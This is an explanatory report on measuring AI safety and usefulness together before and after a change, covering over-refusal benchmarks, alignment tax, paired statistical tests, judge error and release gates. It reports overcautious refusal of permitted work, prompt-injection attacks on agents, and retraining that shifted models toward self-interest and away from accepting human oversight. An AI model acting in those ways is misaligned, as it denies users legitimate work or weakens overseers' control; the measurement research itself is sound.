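# Measuring safety and task completion together when an AI system is changed

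## What is measured before and after a change

Developers often change AI systems by retraining the underlying model, rewriting its instructions, connecting it to new tools or putting a filter between it and its users. Some changes are meant to make the system safer, meaning less likely to harm the user or anyone else, while others are meant to make it more useful. A change meant to improve one quality can damage the other. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may start refusing harmless ones, and a model trained to complete more tasks may take more risks to do so. To find out what a change did, developers therefore have to measure both safety and usefulness before and after it, using the same tests.

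Most of the systems are large language models, programs that are trained on text and answer requests in words. Many are agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a browser, a file system or a robot arm so that they can carry out a task over many steps. An evaluator is the program, person or other model that scores a run of such a system.

### Two evaluators, four outcomes

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) used two safety evaluators to score harm on 356 agent tasks. One was a script, written for each task, that checked the final state of files, databases and websites for a specific bad outcome, such as a deleted protected file or a confidential document posted in public. The other was a language model that read the record of the run and also flagged failed attempts at harm, which the script could not detect. On roughly 6% to 15% of tasks, depending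 on the agent, the language model rated a run safe even though the script had found harm.

A task evaluator scores whether the agent completed the task. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), by Li, Lin and colleagues, has 1,312 tasks on websites, phones and simulated robots. Its evaluator checks whether the agent's answer contains the right text or whether an object ended up in the place the instruction specified. A language model judges the cases that these rule-based checks cannot settle.

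A safety score or a task completion score is misleading on its own. A system that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score, and one that obeys every request gets the highest completion score its abilities allow. Real systems show milder versions of both problems. On the phone tasks in BeSafe-Bench, 79% of runs by GPT-4-1106-Preview, an older OpenAI model, were safe, but that figure includes the 60% of all runs that were safe and left the task unfinished. Li and colleagues call the safety figures on these tasks artificially inflated, because the agents seldom got far enough to trigger the risk. In tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, between 35% and 49% of tasks failed before the agent reached anything dangerous, and the scoring script counted those runs as safe. By contrast, GPT-5 completed 66% of BeSafe-Bench's household planning tasks, more than any other model tested on them,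 but in 41% of all its runs it completed the task and did something unsafe along the way.

A developer can check whether a good safety score is due to inactivity, which is not always the cause. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a test of models that control robots, counted the safe failures in which the robot never touched anything. It found none in 70 of 81 combinations of model and test suite, and in the rest they made up at most 7.2% of safe failures.

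Combining the two scores run by run gives four outcomes, which *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another robot benchmark, calls safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. The share of safe successes is the joint success rate. Every safe run is either finished or unfinished, so

safety score = joint success + share of runs that are safe but unfinished.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, reports the last term as a separate figure. Joint success can be much lower than plain completion. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) found that three web agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% while following the applicable policies.

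### An invented example

Suppose a developer runs an agent on 100 legitimate tasks and then tries two candidate safety fixes on the same tasks. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome, out of 100 tasks | Before | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely (joint success) | 60 | 62 | 80 |
| Completed unsafely | 25 | 3 | 5 |
| Left undone safely | 10 | 33 | 13 |
| Left undone unsafely | 5 | 2 | 2 |
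| Safety score | 70 | 95 | 93 |
| Task completion | 85 | 65 | 85 |

Fix A scores slightly higher on safety than Fix B, 95 to 93. Of Fix A's 25-point gain, 23 points come from additional tasks that the agent leaves undone and 2 from additional tasks it completes safely. Of Fix B's 23-point gain, 3 points come from undone tasks and 20 from safe completions. Only safe completions count toward joint success, so it rises by 2 points with Fix A and 20 with Fix B.

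Task completion alone would also be misleading about Fix A. It falls by 20 points because the agent completes 22 fewer tasks unsafely and 2 more safely. Few owners would want the unsafe completions back as they were, so the drop overstates the loss of useful work. A better objection to Fix A is that the agent abandons tasks that Fix B shows it can do safely.

Even the four-way table doesn't show which tasks changed outcome. Fix A's 62 safe completions might include all of the original 60, or only 45 of them plus 17 others, in which case 15 tasks that used to work have stopped working. To find out, the developer has to compare the versions task by task and then estimate how many of the differences are due to chance.

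The table also counts different ways of not finishing as the same outcome. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests that would cross a safety boundary if carried out carelessly. It has a separate category, deferral, for runs in which the agent stops and asks the user what to do. Deferral differs from giving up because the user may need only a minute to answer, and the agent can then still complete the task.

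### Three test designs

The direct way to fill in such a table is to score every run twice. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) scores each run from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for safety, with 2 as the pass mark on both. ToolEmu, an earlier benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, also gives each run two scores.

Double scoring gives joint success directly, but it doesn't show why a task went undone, since an agent that refused and an agent that tried and failed both score zero. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by writing four versions of each task with the same tools and workflow. The two versions that matter most are one that looks risky but is permitted and one that looks routine but is forbidden. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions but completed 28.7% of the permitted tasks. An "uncensored" version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B completed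 90.2% of the permitted tasks but blocked 66.4% of the forbidden actions. For 16 of the 17 systems, the most common fault was handling the forbidden version correctly but failing the matching permitted one.

A narrower test, used in benchmarks such as AgentDojo, runs the same tasks with and without an attack to measure how much a defence helps during an attack and how much it hinders the agent otherwise. The usual attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) defines two scores for the attacked runs. The attack success rate is how often the agent follows the planted instruction, and task success under attack is how often it still finishes what the user asked for. A developer needs both scores, as well as the completion rate without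 an attack. If a defence halts the agent at the first suspicious sentence, the attack success rate falls to zero, and only the task score under attack shows that the user's tasks went unfinished. If the defence also halts the agent on innocent emails, the completion rate without an attack falls too. This design cannot detect harm that an agent causes with no attacker involved, which BeSafe-Bench tests for. A low attack success rate also covers only the attacks that the testers thought to include.

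For chat models, testers often use separate sets of harmful and harmless requests. The harmless set measures over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a request that does no harm. Typical items sound worse than they are, like a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). XSTest, a widely used collection, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) computes its over-refusal rate from the safe 250 alone, so that correct refusals cannot blur the figure. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write the two scores as conditional probabilities:

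over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

Across 21 open models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.032). Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. Qwen did better on both measures, which could not happen if safety and usefulness traded off at a fixed rate across models.

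*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports something close to the opposite, a correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. The two studies used different models and prompts, and they measured slightly different things. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for unsafe content, so a model could pass by answering a harmful prompt harmlessly instead of refusing, whereas *SSP-Bench* interprets its result as being about refusals of harmful prompts. A correlation across finished models is also weak evidence of how a particular change affects a given model.

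*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this because it measured refusals during safety training. The researchers mixed 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, into 20,000 ordinary examples. Two of their three models ended up giving safe responses to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but rejections of prompts that only looked harmful rose above 20%. Both kinds of refusal increased because the models treated the two kinds of prompt as similar. Ordinary safety training does seem to produce a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones if nobody works against it, but Qwen-2.5-7B's scores in the 21-model audit suggest that much of this trade-off is avoidable.

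Separate request sets cannot measure joint success, because no request belongs to both. The over-refusal rate also depends heavily on which harmless requests are included. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer can handle this second problem. Beam, an open-weight model, had a low compliance rate on harmless requests close to dangerous topics. Its developers then ran it on 100,000 prompts sampled from real conversations. It refused 2.3% of them, while two comparable models refused 2.7% and 4.3%, so its caution was limited to requests near the dangerous topics.

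### Regressions and untargeted dimensions

A regression occurs when a change makes the system worse at something it did acceptably before. Regressions often occur on an untargeted dimension, which is a quality the change was not meant to affect and the developer may not be measuring. A change that raises one score without lowering any other is called a Pareto improvement, but the term covers only the scores that were measured, so an unmeasured quality may still have gotten worse.

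Yang and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite an agent's stated next thought before the agent acts on it, to correct needless refusals and unsafe plans. Across ten systems, completion of risky-looking permitted tasks rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and blocking of disguised forbidden actions rose by 5.4. For GPT-5.5, completion of the permitted tasks rose from 28.7% to 57.8% while blocking stayed at 99.5%. This is a Pareto improvement on those two scores, but the safety score pooled over all four versions of the tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Since blocking of disguised forbidden actions did not change, the loss must come from the other three versions: the openly harmful requests, the easy harmless ones, or the risky-looking permitted ones that the agent had started to carry out.

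The remedy that Lu and colleagues tried had a different side effect. Before safety training, they added a stage that teaches the model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. With this stage, Llama-3-8B gave real answers to 85% of the harmless lookalikes in one large test set, up from 59%, and its safety score fell from 93% to 91%. Its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, also fell, from 45% to 39%, though the stage was not meant to affect science knowledge. The researchers found this drop because they also ran a set of knowledge tests.

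A new version of a product can regress in the same way, and a plain refusal rate may not reveal it. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three forms each, identical except for the biological risk of the target. They scored models on Youden's J, the rate of warranted refusals minus the rate of unwarranted ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 19 models but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Claude Opus, and its detection at the riskiest level was no better than theirs.

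### The phrase "alignment tax"

Since at least 2021, researchers have used the term "alignment tax" for the loss of ability that can come from making a model safe. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) ran the same ability tests with and without a prompt designed to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. Small models lost some ability under the prompt, while large ones lost hardly any or improved.

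Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the phrase "alignment tax" for a drop in performance they measured after training GPT-3 on human ratings to produce InstructGPT. The model got worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training objective back in reduced the declines on every test, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on three of them.

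Later writers used the term more broadly. *Code Red!* (2025) distinguishes a tax on performance from taxes on development cost and on time to release. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) looked for a tax after training a model to decline questions it could not answer, and found almost none. One judge's helpfulness rating went from 5.56 to 5.54 out of 10, and the other's from 8.62 to 8.61. A forum essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, argues that the tax can fall below zero, and quotes a finding that it occurs only in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tax therefore varies with the size of the model and the method.

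### Should a safety fix be allowed to cost anything?

One reason to require that a safety fix preserve utility is that a safety score can rise while the system becomes less useful. GuardAgent, a tool that writes small programs to vet an agent's actions, raised GPT-5.5's rate of blocking forbidden actions in the AgentBoundary tests from 99.5% to 99.9%. A developer who measured only that rate would have recorded an improvement, but completion of permitted tasks fell from 28.7% to 18.2%.

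Another reason is that people do not have to accept a fix. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and that the tax would push users towards more capable, less safe models. The ordinary version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, against 90.2% for the uncensored version. Someone whose legitimate work kept failing would have a strong motive to switch, and would lose a third of the protection against forbidden actions by doing so. The pressure is greater still in automated research, where, as Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step of a chained protein-design process ends the whole process.

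Users can also get past a refusal by explaining why they are asking. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) simulated users with harmless aims whose first message sounded suspicious. The 14 models' first answers supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information these users needed. The models gave more information once the users explained themselves, and conversations that began with a flat refusal ended about as harmful, on a five-point scale, as those that began with help, so the initial refusal added little lasting safety. The study did not test malicious users, but nothing obvious stops them from offering the same explanations.

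Finally, leaving a task undone can itself do harm, as when an agent breaks no rules during an aircraft emergency but never finishes the checklist. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this idea to AI research by rating requests on how much a refusal would set back safety work. It gives a high rating to a request to build a test of whether models become erratic under emotional strain. The concern about harm from refusals is so far mostly theoretical in that setting, because only one of five models ever declined the two kinds of request rated high, and it did so less than 1% of the time.

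The counterargument is that some harms are severe enough to justify losing some utility. *BARC-Bench* credits an agent with safety on a task only if all five attempts are free of violations, because a single violation can do great damage. Li and colleagues also think stopping a risky operation early can be preferable, even if the task then fails. Biology is the hardest case. Weidener and colleagues cite a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and a 2023 exercise in which chatbots took less than an hour to suggest possible pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training. They also say nobody yet knows whether strict refusals deny attackers meaningful help or mainly obstruct legitimate research. But when the possible harm is an epidemic, a developer can reasonably accept a known loss of utility before that question is answered.

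In the invented example, Fix A leaves 5 unsafe runs in 100 and Fix B leaves 7, so the disagreement is over whether avoiding 2 unsafe runs justifies giving up 18 safe completions. If undone tasks do no harm of their own, Fix A is the better choice whenever one unsafe run is worse than the loss of nine finished tasks. That is plainly the case when the unsafe run leaks a pathogen design, but not when it misfiles an expense claim.

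Yang and colleagues state a goal that both sides could accept, which is to complete as many permitted tasks as possible without exceeding a ceiling on the rate of unsafe actions. With the ceiling at 5%, only Fix A qualifies. At 7%, both qualify, and Fix B is better because it completes far more permitted tasks. On this view, a safety fix may reduce task completion, but only as much as the ceiling requires. The developer has to set the ceiling according to how serious the harm is, before looking at which fix it favours.

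## Telling a real regression from run-to-run noise

A developer who runs the same test twice on an unchanged system will usually get two different scores. Before blaming a change for a lower score, the developer needs to know how much the score varies between runs of the unchanged system.

### Why an unchanged system gets different scores

Language models write in small units of text called tokens and normally choose each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, twice at a temperature of 0.7 on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. The two runs had the same outcome, right or wrong, on only 31 of them. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely token, but Kaplan found that the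 outputs from two computers still diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines rounded long sums differently.

Agents' results also vary because websites and tools respond differently from one run to the next, and because a wrong step early in a run can affect everything after it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares agent tests to the "flaky" tests of ordinary software, which pass one day and fail the next even though the program hasn't changed.

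The score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise, and calls the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question prediction noise. Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions from a large pool. Model A gets 50 right, model B gets 52, and both models always give the same answers. Rerunning the test changes nothing, but another 100 questions could easily put A ahead, because the number of correct answers typically varies by about 5 from one set of questions to another. The two kinds of noise add up:

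total variance = variance of the expected score across questions + average variance of the answers to one question

Prediction noise is all that matters if the developer cares only about these exact questions, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public. A developer who wants to know how the system will do on users' future tasks has to count both prediction noise and data noise. Wang criticises error bars based only on repeated runs on the same questions, because they leave out data noise.

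### Comparing versions task by task

Both versions tend to find the same tasks hard, and a developer can use this to remove much of the noise. In a paired comparison, the developer runs both versions on the same tasks and subtracts the old score from the new one on each task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for language models, and Wang builds on them. With N tasks, the standard error of the average difference, meaning its typical chance error, is

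SE = √(Var(new − old) / N), where Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

The covariance is large when the two versions pass and fail the same tasks, and it reduces the standard error.

Here is an invented example with 200 tasks, each run once per version.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 156 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 24 |

The old version passes 170 of 200 tasks and the new one passes 162, so the pass rate falls by 4 points, from 85% to 81%. Comparing only the two averages gives a standard error of 3.8 points. Pairing the results by task reduces it to 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval for the change of about −8.3 to +0.3 points.

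McNemar's exact test asks whether the 20 tasks that switched outcome could have split 14 to 6 by chance. If the change had no effect, a task would be as likely to switch in one direction as in the other, so the switches would behave like 20 coin tosses:

p = 2 × P(at least 14 heads in 20 tosses) = 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12

A change with no effect would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. That is too often to call the drop a regression at the usual 5% level.

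Running each task several times would help, but only with prediction noise. With K runs of each version on each task, the standard error becomes

SE = √[(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N]

where both variances refer to the difference between the versions. If prediction noise made up three quarters of the variance in the example, five runs per task would cut the standard error from 2.2 to 1.4 points. No number of reruns would bring it below 1.1, because the same 200 tasks would still stand in for all the others. To go lower, the developer needs more tasks.

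Wang found that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable at the 5% level if the developer compares only their overall scores. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, data noise was about a sixth as large as prediction noise. Averaging over five successive saved versions of each model raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

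For a quick estimate with one run per task, Wang suggests using the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the pass rate. In the invented example, that gives 2.5 points, close to the correct 2.2. But all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and safety scores might behave differently.

### Showing that a change did no harm

The p-value of 0.12 does not show that the new version is as good as the old one, because a small enough test would almost never find a significant difference, even after a serious regression. Non-inferiority testing instead requires the developer to show that the change did no meaningful harm. Before the test, the developer sets a margin, which is the largest loss that would not count as a meaningful regression. The change passes only if even the worst value in the confidence interval is a smaller loss than the margin.

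With a margin of 3 points, the change passes if the whole interval lies above −3, and a regression is proven if the whole interval lies below zero. The interval in the example runs from −8.3 to +0.3, so it meets neither condition. The developer can't honestly report "no regression", especially as the best estimate, a 4-point loss, is outside the margin.

A clearer answer takes many more tasks. If about 10% of tasks switch outcome, as in the example, a developer needs about 870 tasks for an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change with a 3-point margin. About the same number gives an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point drop, which is the test's power for a drop of that size. The developer also has to set the margin before seeing the interval, since a 9-point margin chosen afterward would clear the new version.

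Kaplan's study followed the full procedure, with a limit on gains as well as losses, which makes it an equivalence test. It tested whether methods for running a model more cheaply make its answers worse. A language model rated answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. Before the run, Kaplan set 0.3 points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. A method counted as equivalent if the 90% interval for its effect lay entirely within ±0.3. (The interval is 90% because the procedure tests each limit separately at the 5% level.) Storing the model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 met this standard. Storing them in 3 bits did not, and it lowered ratings by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics.

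### AgentAssay's three verdicts

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool for agents that can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail". The tool runs an agent repeatedly on one scenario and computes a confidence interval for its pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above a required rate, "fail" if it is all below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs gets "inconclusive" after 50 runs and after 100. After 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

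For comparing versions, Bhardwaj puts the cost of detecting a 10-point drop at about 100 runs per scenario. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer knows about the old version. Take pass rates of 90% and 80%, a one-sided test at 5% and 90% power. If the 90% is a fixed requirement, or so well established that its error is negligible, the calculation is

n = (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.10² ≈ 101

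If the developer has to sample both versions, both pass rates are uncertain:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.10² ≈ 215 runs of each version

One hundred runs per scenario is the right number for comparing against a fixed baseline, but a fresh comparison needs more than twice as many. Even at 100 runs each, 50 scenarios take 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj prices at $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents on the most capable models.

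The verdict rule for comparing versions also misses many real regressions. It returns "fail" only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest drop the developer wants to detect. Suppose that smallest drop is 10 points and the true drop is exactly 10. However many runs there are, the observed drop will be below 10 about half the time, so the rule will miss about half of these regressions, not the 10% expected from the power calculation.

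A "pass" is also too easy to get. It requires only a non-significant difference and adequate power, which is a weaker standard than non-inferiority. With 215 runs of each version, an observed fall from 90% to 85% has a one-sided p of about 0.06 and would pass, even though the best estimate is a 5-point loss.

A sequential test can reduce the number of runs needed. This method, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, updates the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough. It needs a little over 50 runs on average to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%. Bhardwaj's second method records more than pass or fail. It reduces each run to 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was, and then tests whether the averages of these numbers differ between versions. This could reveal a change in behavior that the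 developers weren't targeting, such as an agent that still succeeds but now takes twice as many steps.

Bhardwaj tried the tool on five models in three scenarios, with 7,605 runs in all. Sequential testing stopped after 22 runs on average instead of 100. The 14-number comparison flagged a difference 86% of the time, while tests of the pass rate never did. These results are little evidence that the tool catches regressions, because the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout and Bhardwaj had not yet tested the tool on deliberately damaged agents. Without a known regression, we can't tell how many of the flagged differences were harmful, or even real. Sequential testing stopped early because the agents never failed. Bhardwaj also reports saving 100% by reusing stored records of earlier runs, but a new version has no earlier runs, so the developer still has to pay for new ones.

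### Many dimensions and rare harms

A developer looking for damage on untargeted dimensions has to test many of them, and each test can raise a false alarm. If a harmless change goes through 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 has to reach 0.25%. AgentAssay uses the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the next smallest with 5% divided by 19, and so on. Holm gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real effects.

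Either correction makes regressions harder to find. A single test that detects a given loss 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only about 41% of the time at the 0.25% level. Getting back to 80% takes about 1.9 times as many tasks. A developer who worries more about missing harm than about false alarms may reasonably skip the correction, treat every alarm as provisional and rerun the affected dimension on new tasks.

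Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If a change has to pass on all 20 dimensions, a harmful change is unlikely to pass, but so is a harmless one. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing on each dimension independently, it passes on all 20 only about 1% of the time. Real dimensions are usually correlated, which makes both problems milder than these figures suggest.

Rare harms are hard to rule out because a test may not contain a single example. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

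(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Zero violations in 100 runs are thus compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 300 runs with a rate of up to about 1%. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without it. The approximation is poor for very small n, but the exact formula also allows high rates there. An agent that has no violations in five attempts at a task, the standard in *BARC-Bench*, could still have a violation rate of 45% on that task.

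The runs also have to be independent. Ten wordings of one request provide less evidence than ten unrelated requests, because a model that handles one wording safely will probably handle the others safely too.

### Detecting drift that nobody intended

Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) applied several of these methods to models' dispositions, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down. Retraining a model for an unrelated purpose can shift these dispositions. To produce such shifts on purpose, Kaplan retrained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

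Kaplan tested three dispositions unrelated to medicine: self-interest, acceptance of human oversight, and refusal of harmful requests. Kaplan measured self-interest by whether the model turned down resources or powers that its task did not require. The self-interest and oversight tests each had 30 questions, with six wordings of each question. Because answers to different wordings of a question resemble one another, Kaplan calculated the intervals as if each test had 30 independent items rather than 180.

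In the first check, a null test, every model answered every question twice and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 models and settings, the number expected by chance. A typical model's two sets of answers differed by about 3 percentage points.

A test that never finds anything would pass that check, so Kaplan also needed positive controls, cases where the drift is known to exist. The model trained only on harmful answers gave the desirable reply to self-interest questions 12 points less often than the model trained only on correct ones. Because both models were retrained, comparing them separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of retraining itself. Retraining was not always harmless even with correct content, since Llama refused 19 points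 fewer harmful requests after training on correct medical advice alone, though Kaplan had not planned that comparison in advance.

Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for self-interest in Qwen when the model reasoned before answering, and between 11 and 23 points for harmful requests, which had only 35 questions. Misalignment rates of 0.4% and 0.9% are typical of published results in this research, and telling them apart takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

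A preliminary run showed that averaging over dimensions can hide a large drop in one of them. The harmful training had no detectable effect on the average of seven dispositions (−2.6 points, interval −8.2 to +2.4), but the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. Picking the largest of several drops tends to exaggerate its size, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study, where the drop was 12 points.

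Kaplan fixed the equivalence bound in advance in the earlier study of answer quality. In this study, Kaplan instead calculated afterwards how large a drift could still be hidden in each result that showed none. For a Qwen model whose training answers were 75% harmful, the bound on self-interest was ±3 points. Bounds calculated afterwards are useful, but they are weaker evidence than passing a test with a margin set in advance.

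The bound also applies only to the settings tested. With its reasoning switched off, the same model gave the desirable reply 30 points less often than the model trained on correct advice. A developer who tested only the default setting would have approved the model without seeing this large change.

### When the evaluator is wrong

The calculations so far take the evaluator's verdicts as correct. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, model what happens when a language model acts as judge and makes mistakes. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. Then

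reported failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

Suppose a judge flags 90% of failures (its TPR) and wrongly flags 10% of successes (its FPR). If a change raises the true failure rate from 15% to 19%, the reported rate rises from 22% to 25.2%. Both reported rates are too high, and the reported rise is 3.2 points instead of 4, so the developer needs more tasks to detect it.

A judge that is uniformly too strict or too lenient has little effect on a comparison, because its bias affects both versions. In Kaplan's study of answer quality, a second judge's ratings differed from the first's by a constant 0.36 points, but both judges ranked the methods in the same order. A comparison can mislead when the change being tested alters the judge's error rates. If a new prompt makes answers shorter and the judge flags 13% of good answers instead of 10%, the reported failure rate rises by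 about 2.5 points with no change in quality. Scoring the runs with a second evaluator of a different kind can reveal this problem.

Feng and colleagues correct for the judge by having people label a small sample of answers, which provides estimates of the TPR and FPR. The developer then applies the judge to a much larger sample. To show that the true failure rate is below a limit a, the developer first converts the limit to the judge's scale, a′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a. The reported rate then has to be lower than

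a′ − 1.645 × √[a′(1 − a′)/n_judged + a² TPR(1 − TPR)/n_bad + (1 − a)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n_good]

where n_bad and n_good are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human-labelled sample. The last two terms account for the uncertainty about the judge, and they can be the largest by far. Suppose the limit is 5%, the judge has the rates above, and the developer has 10,000 judged answers but only 100 human labels, 20 bad and 80 good. If the developer knew the judge's rates exactly, a reported rate below 13.4% would be enough. With rates estimated from 100 labels, it has to be below 8.7%. Even a perfect system would have a reported rate of about 10%, because of the judge's false positives, so it would usually fail. More judged answers would hardly help, while more human labels would.

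Judges also disagree, and ordinary error bars don't account for this. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. In this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for judges and prompt wording.

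Collecting more data with the same judge can make confidence intervals less reliable. In Messing's simulated comparisons of chatbots, one judge scored the answers with one prompt. With 100 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the average verdict of the full set of judges and prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's verdicts. On the safety test, using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings with eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

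Kaplan's drift study measured how consistently one classifier labels the same reply, while Messing measured how far different judges disagree, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kaplan's classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise in self-interest comparisons, and Kaplan concluded that more questions would help more than a better scorer. Much of the disagreement Messing found would cancel in a before-and-after comparison, because a strict judge is strict with both versions. A judge's preference for one version's style would remain, and Messing's model does not yet measure it.

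### Release gates

Many developers put these comparisons into a release gate, an automatic test that a change must pass before it reaches users. A guide by Anthropic recommends collecting 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work and running them whenever someone changes the agent's instructions or settings. If the pass rate drops, a person reviews the change before it goes in. After each failure in live use, the responsible team writes a test that reproduces it and keeps that test in the suite.

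The guide's example comes from an insurer whose coding agent was told not to log the contents of customer requests and responses. Suppose someone deletes that line to shorten the instructions, thinking a separate script already catches personal data. On the next run, the agent logs a free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number. The script misses it because nobody had marked the field as personal, but another check fails because it detects the logged response, so someone restores the line.

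A small suite is good at catching a change that makes the agent fail a particular task every time, because a single run of that task is enough to show it. An intermittent failure is harder to catch. If the success rate on a task falls from nearly 100% to 70%, one run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, and three runs have a 34% chance.

McNemar's test detects a general decline at the 5% level only if at least six tasks newly fail, even when none newly passes. The table shows what this requirement means for suites of different sizes, with one run per task. It assumes the easiest case, in which a change permanently breaks some share of all tasks and nothing else varies. The last column gives the highest overall failure rate at which a run of the suite would still show no failures at least 5% of the time.

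| Tasks in suite | Smallest significant drop | Chance of detecting a change that breaks 10% of tasks | Chance if it breaks 3% | Failure rate still possible after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 26% |
| 20 | 30 points | 1% | under 0.1% | 14% |
| 50 | 12 points | 38% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 200 | 3 points | over 99% | 56% | 1.5% |

A 3-point drop will almost never be statistically significant on a suite of 20 to 50 tasks. Anthropic's tests initially missed a loss of about that size after a change to Claude Code. OpenAI's *Evaluations Example* uses an even smaller suite, ten lists of phone notifications for a model to summarise. It detects a prompt change, but that change tells the model to write longer summaries than necessary, and the grader checks for short ones.

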